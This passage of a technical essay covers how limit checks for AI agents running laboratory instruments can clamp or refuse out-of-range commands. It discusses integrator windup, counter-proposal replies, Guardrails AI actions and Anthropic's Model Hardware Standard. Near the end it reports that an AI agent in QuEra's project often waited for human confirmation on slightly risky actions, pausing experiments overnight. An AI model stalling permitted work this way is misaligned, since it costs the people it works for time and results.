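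MagScope has such a tolerance. It warns only if the clipped and requested positions differ by more than roughly one part in 100,000, the default tolerance in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. If the motor's limit were 100,000 nm, a request for 100,000.5 nm would produce no warning, which is reasonable for a motor with a typical settling tolerance of 10 nm.

The same proportion would be far too loose for a laser. One part in 100,000 of 400 THz is 4 GHz, whereas *Holding the Light* (2026), by the quantum computer company QuEra, gives 1 kHz as an illustration of how precisely the company's lasers must hold their frequency. A tolerance should therefore be based on the resolution of the particular instrument.

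Steps can also cause false refusals. Dawn's *IO Limits* describes a check for device inputs and outputs that requires a value to be a whole number of steps above the minimum. If a pump has a minimum of zero and steps of 0.1 mL/min, a rate of 0.3 mL/min should pass. But ordinary computer arithmetic stores 0.1 and 0.3 only approximately, and dividing 0.3 by 0.1 can leave a remainder of almost 0.1, so a check that required a remainder of exactly zero would refuse this valid rate.

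### Windup in a control loop

Some commands come from a control loop, in which software measures a quantity, calculates a correction and sends a new command, often many times a minute. Many temperature controllers calculate the heating power v as:

v = K_p × e + I, where dI/dt = K_i × e

Here e is the target temperature minus the measured one. The integral I grows for as long as the reactor is too cold, which lets the controller reach the power that holds the target exactly. If the heater is already at full power, the error can persist however much power the controller commands, and the integral keeps growing, which is called integrator windup.

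Suppose the heater's maximum is 100 W, the target is 70 °C, K_p is 2 W per °C, and K_i is 1 W per °C per minute. I is 60 W when a cold feed starts, and the feed keeps the reactor at 60 °C for 20 minutes despite full heating. With an error of 10 °C, I grows by 10 W per minute and reaches 260 W. The controller's output is then 280 W, but the heater delivers only 100 W.

When the feed ends and the reactor returns to 70 °C, the error is zero but I is still at least 260 W, so the heater stays at full power and the reactor overshoots. Even if the temperature levelled off at 75 °C, I would shrink by only 5 W per minute, and the demand would take another 30 minutes to fall below 100 W.

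Back-calculation prevents this by feeding the difference between the applied and demanded power back into the integral:

dI/dt = K_i × e + (applied − v) / τ

The time τ sets how quickly the correction acts. If τ is 2 minutes, the demand during the cold feed settles at 120 W and I settles at 100 W, because the 20 W shortfall divided by 2 minutes cancels the growth of 10 W per minute. As soon as the reactor passes 70 °C, the demand drops below 100 W and the heater begins to turn down.

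This only works if the controller has the applied value. If a lower layer silently clamps 280 W to 100 W, the controller calculates a difference of zero and winds up as before. If the server supports limit bits, the controller could instead stop increasing I whenever they show that the heater is at its upper limit.

Refusal can be worse than a silent clamp here. Suppose the heater is holding the reactor steady at 70 W and someone raises the target by 20 °C. The demand jumps to 110 W, and the limit check refuses it. The heater stays at 70 W, the error stays at 20 °C, and the integral term I grows by 20 W per minute, so each later demand is further above the limit and the check refuses it too. The heater would never reach the 100 W it could safely deliver.

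A language model is too slow to read each reply from such a loop, so the loop's own code has to use the applied values. The agent could receive a summary, such as how long the heater spent at its limit.

### Refusing with a counter-proposal

When the agent chooses a condition for an experiment, there is usually time to ask again. The limit check can refuse the whole request, name the limit and offer complete combinations that it has already checked. For the reactor, with a joint limit that keeps the temperature after a cooling failure to 130 °C, the reply could be:

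```
REFUSED      No part of this request has taken effect
Requested    110 °C; 60 mL of B at 2.0 mL/min
Limit        Temperature no higher than 80 °C (reactor seal)
Reactor now  25 °C; pump off
Option 1     Heat to 80 °C, then dose 60 mL at 1.25 mL/min (48 min)
Option 2     Heat to 80 °C, then dose 30 mL at 2.0 mL/min (15 min)
Checked      About 130 °C after a cooling failure, for both options
Not checked  Yield; later steps in the script
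To proceed   Send a complete new request
```

Option 1 keeps the full amount of B but takes longer. Option 2 keeps the dosing rate but halves the amount of B, which changes its ratio to A. With a projection, a measure of distance would determine which change is made, whereas here the agent can choose the one that suits its experiment. It can also decline both, which saves the reagents if it couldn't answer its question with either.

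The agent has to send its choice as a new request. The limit check then runs again, because the reactor may have changed. The requested and applied values now match, which keeps the record correct and avoids the action aliasing that projection causes. A laboratory could use single-use tokens, as in the trapped-ion system that the University of Maryland describes, to stop an agent from getting approval for 1.25 mL/min and then sending 2.0.

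Counter-proposals have weaknesses. A language model might accept the first option every time without checking how it affects the experiment, in which case the method would do little more than clamp the command, and more slowly. A numerical optimiser cannot use the reply unless someone writes code to convert it into new search limits. The software should not offer any combination as safe without data on the reaction's rate and heat release.

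### "Fix" and "reask" in Guardrails AI

Software developers face a similar choice when a language model's output fails a check. Guardrails AI is a programming library that checks such outputs, and its *Validator OnFail Actions* lists what the library can do after a failure. With "fix", the library replaces the output with a corrected value that the check supplies. With "reask", it prompts the model again and includes the error, up to a limit the developer sets.

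In a toy example from the documentation, a check for offensive words receives "damn you!". The fix deletes the offending word and returns "you!", which passes the check but no longer means anything. With "reask", the model could write a new sentence instead.

If a laboratory put the library between a language model and the reactor, the main options would have these effects:

| Action | Effect on the request for 110 °C and 2.0 mL/min |
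|---|---|
| "fix" | 80 °C replaces 110 °C, with no new prompt to the model |
| "reask" | The model gets the error and writes a new request |
| "fix_reask" | 80 °C replaces 110 °C, and the library asks the model again only if the corrected request fails |
| "filter" | The temperature disappears from the request, but the dosing rate stays |
| "exception" | The program gets an error and has to handle it |
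| "noop" | 110 °C goes through, and the library logs the failure |

"Filter" would be dangerous here because the pump could dose B into a reactor at 25 °C. "Fix_reask" repairs simple errors without delay and asks again about the others, which seems a good compromise. However, its second check would catch the combination of 80 °C and 2.0 mL/min only if a developer had written a rule for the joint limit.

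The library's range check (Guardrails AI, 2024) defaults to "noop", so a developer who sets limits but forgets to choose an action gets a log entry and no protection. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends fixes and reasks for simple uses and exceptions for more complex ones, because an exception lets the program respond differently to different errors. This advice comes from work with text and structured data, and the page gives no test results for it.

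### Limits published in advance

An agent that is given the limits before it plans will send fewer requests that need changing. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices. MHS began as a collaboration with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus.

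Under MHS, each device has a driver that accepts simple commands such as "read" and "write". Users can add information about the device in ordinary language, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits the software will enforce. According to Anthropic, the file contains everything the agent needs to operate the device.

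QuEra, which used MHS to let Claude develop a laser controller, reports that the standard enforces each device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. The limits would therefore still apply if an agent misread the reference file. Neither QuEra nor Anthropic specifies whether an out-of-range write is refused or clamped, or what the reply contains. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* noted that Anthropic had not yet announced a public schema (the formal description of the data format), which might settle this.

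Partners' tests add only a little information. The blog essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. These were refusals, but the three faults the essay names concern the state of the equipment, not out-of-range settings.

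Published limits also have to be complete to be useful. The OPC Foundation warns that if a server does not publish an instrument's full range, clients commonly assume the full range of the data type. For a temperature stored as a signed 16-bit integer, that range would be −32,768 to 32,767.

No list can include every joint limit. QuEra's agent tuned twelve interdependent feedback parameters, which form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and engineers would have to find out which of these need a limit. The agent evaluated roughly 12,500 settings, and the system detected and reverted any that made the laser lose its lock, so QuEra did not try to list the bad combinations in advance. Reverting is sensible for a laser that can recover in seconds, but B cannot be removed from a reactor once the pump has added it.

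Some limits are also formulas, which a table of minimums and maximums cannot express. Rockwell Automation's *Please enter a value within range* notes that the allowed range of one setting may depend on others. A laboratory can let the agent submit a complete combination of settings for checking without running it. The agent could then ask whether 80 °C and 1.25 mL/min would be allowed together, even if the formula were too complicated to publish.

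### A decision table

The suitable response depends on whether the change is within the instrument's resolution, whether the command moves the apparatus towards safety, whether it comes from a fast control loop or is a one-off experimental setting, and whether a joint limit applies. The limit check uses the first row of the table that fits the command. The table follows from the cases above and has not been tested in a laboratory.

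| Command | Only separate limits apply | A joint limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| The change is within the instrument's resolution | Apply the rounded value and return it | Round towards the safe side and check the combination again |
| The command moves the apparatus towards safety | Clamp at once and report the change | Clamp if the resulting combination is safe; otherwise use a fixed fallback |
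| Fast control loop | Clamp and return the applied value every time | Adjust the linked settings together by a fixed rule and return all applied values |
| One-off experimental setting | Refuse, and offer the nearest allowed value | Refuse, and offer complete combinations |

Commands that move towards safety come before the other large changes because a delay could cause an accident. Engineers must write a rule for them in advance. Suppose the coolant rule applies when the reactor is above 65 °C and warming. In the earlier example, the reactor is at 70 °C and warming, so when the agent requests 12 L/min, the limit check immediately raises the flow to the pump's maximum of 10 L/min and reports the change. If the reactor is stable at 40 °C, the rule does not apply and the same request is a one-off setting. The limit check then refuses it, which gives the agent a chance to notice that it meant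 1.2 L/min.

The 110 °C request is a harder test. Under the table's criteria, the software should refuse it, because the 30 °C change is far larger than the heater's resolution and the command comes from an experimental plan, not a control loop. An engineer could not write a simple rule that cooler is safer either, since a cooler reactor accumulates more B. If someone has entered the joint limit, the agent gets the two options in the reply above. If only the seal limit exists, the software offers 80 °C, the agent sends it with the original 2.0 mL/min, and the request passes. The reactor would then run under the same conditions as after a clamp.

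The table thus cannot replace a missing joint limit on temperature and dosing. The reply can at least include a warning that nobody has set one, so that the agent can look for data on the reaction or ask a chemist.

A refusal during a run needs a time limit, because the instrument keeps running on its old settings while the agent decides what to do next. If a pump is already dosing and can safely be stopped, the laboratory could set it to stop after five minutes without a valid new request.

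### The cost of asking again

Each refusal requires at least one more exchange with the agent. If the reply contains only an error code, an agent that lowers its request by 10 °C at a time would need four requests to get from 110 °C to 80 °C. If the reply also states the limit, the agent would need two. The reply should also list every violated limit. If a request breaks three limits and the software reports them one at a time, the agent may have to submit it four times.

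Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how long the agent takes to respond and how often a clamped run would be useless. Suppose a run takes 60 minutes and a refusal adds one minute. On time alone, refusing is better if more than one in 60 clamped runs would fail to answer the agent's question. For most experimental settings, the failure rate would easily exceed that.

Refusing a command can waste more time than clamping it if nobody answers until morning. An eight-hour delay is longer than a useless one-hour run, although the run also consumes reagents. Such delays can happen even when the agent works at night. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that in QuEra's project Claude often waited for a person to confirm any action it judged slightly risky, so experiments sometimes paused overnight. QuEra still considered too much caution better than too little.

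A laboratory can avoid some of these delays by letting the agent include a tolerance in its original request. For example, the agent could ask for 110 °C but accept anything down to 90 °C. A reactor with a limit of 100 °C would then run at 100 °C without another exchange, provided the full combination passed the check. The reactor with the 80 °C seal would still refuse, because 80 °C is below the agent's range. The agent could also name a second experiment to run after a refusal, so the equipment would not stand idle until morning.
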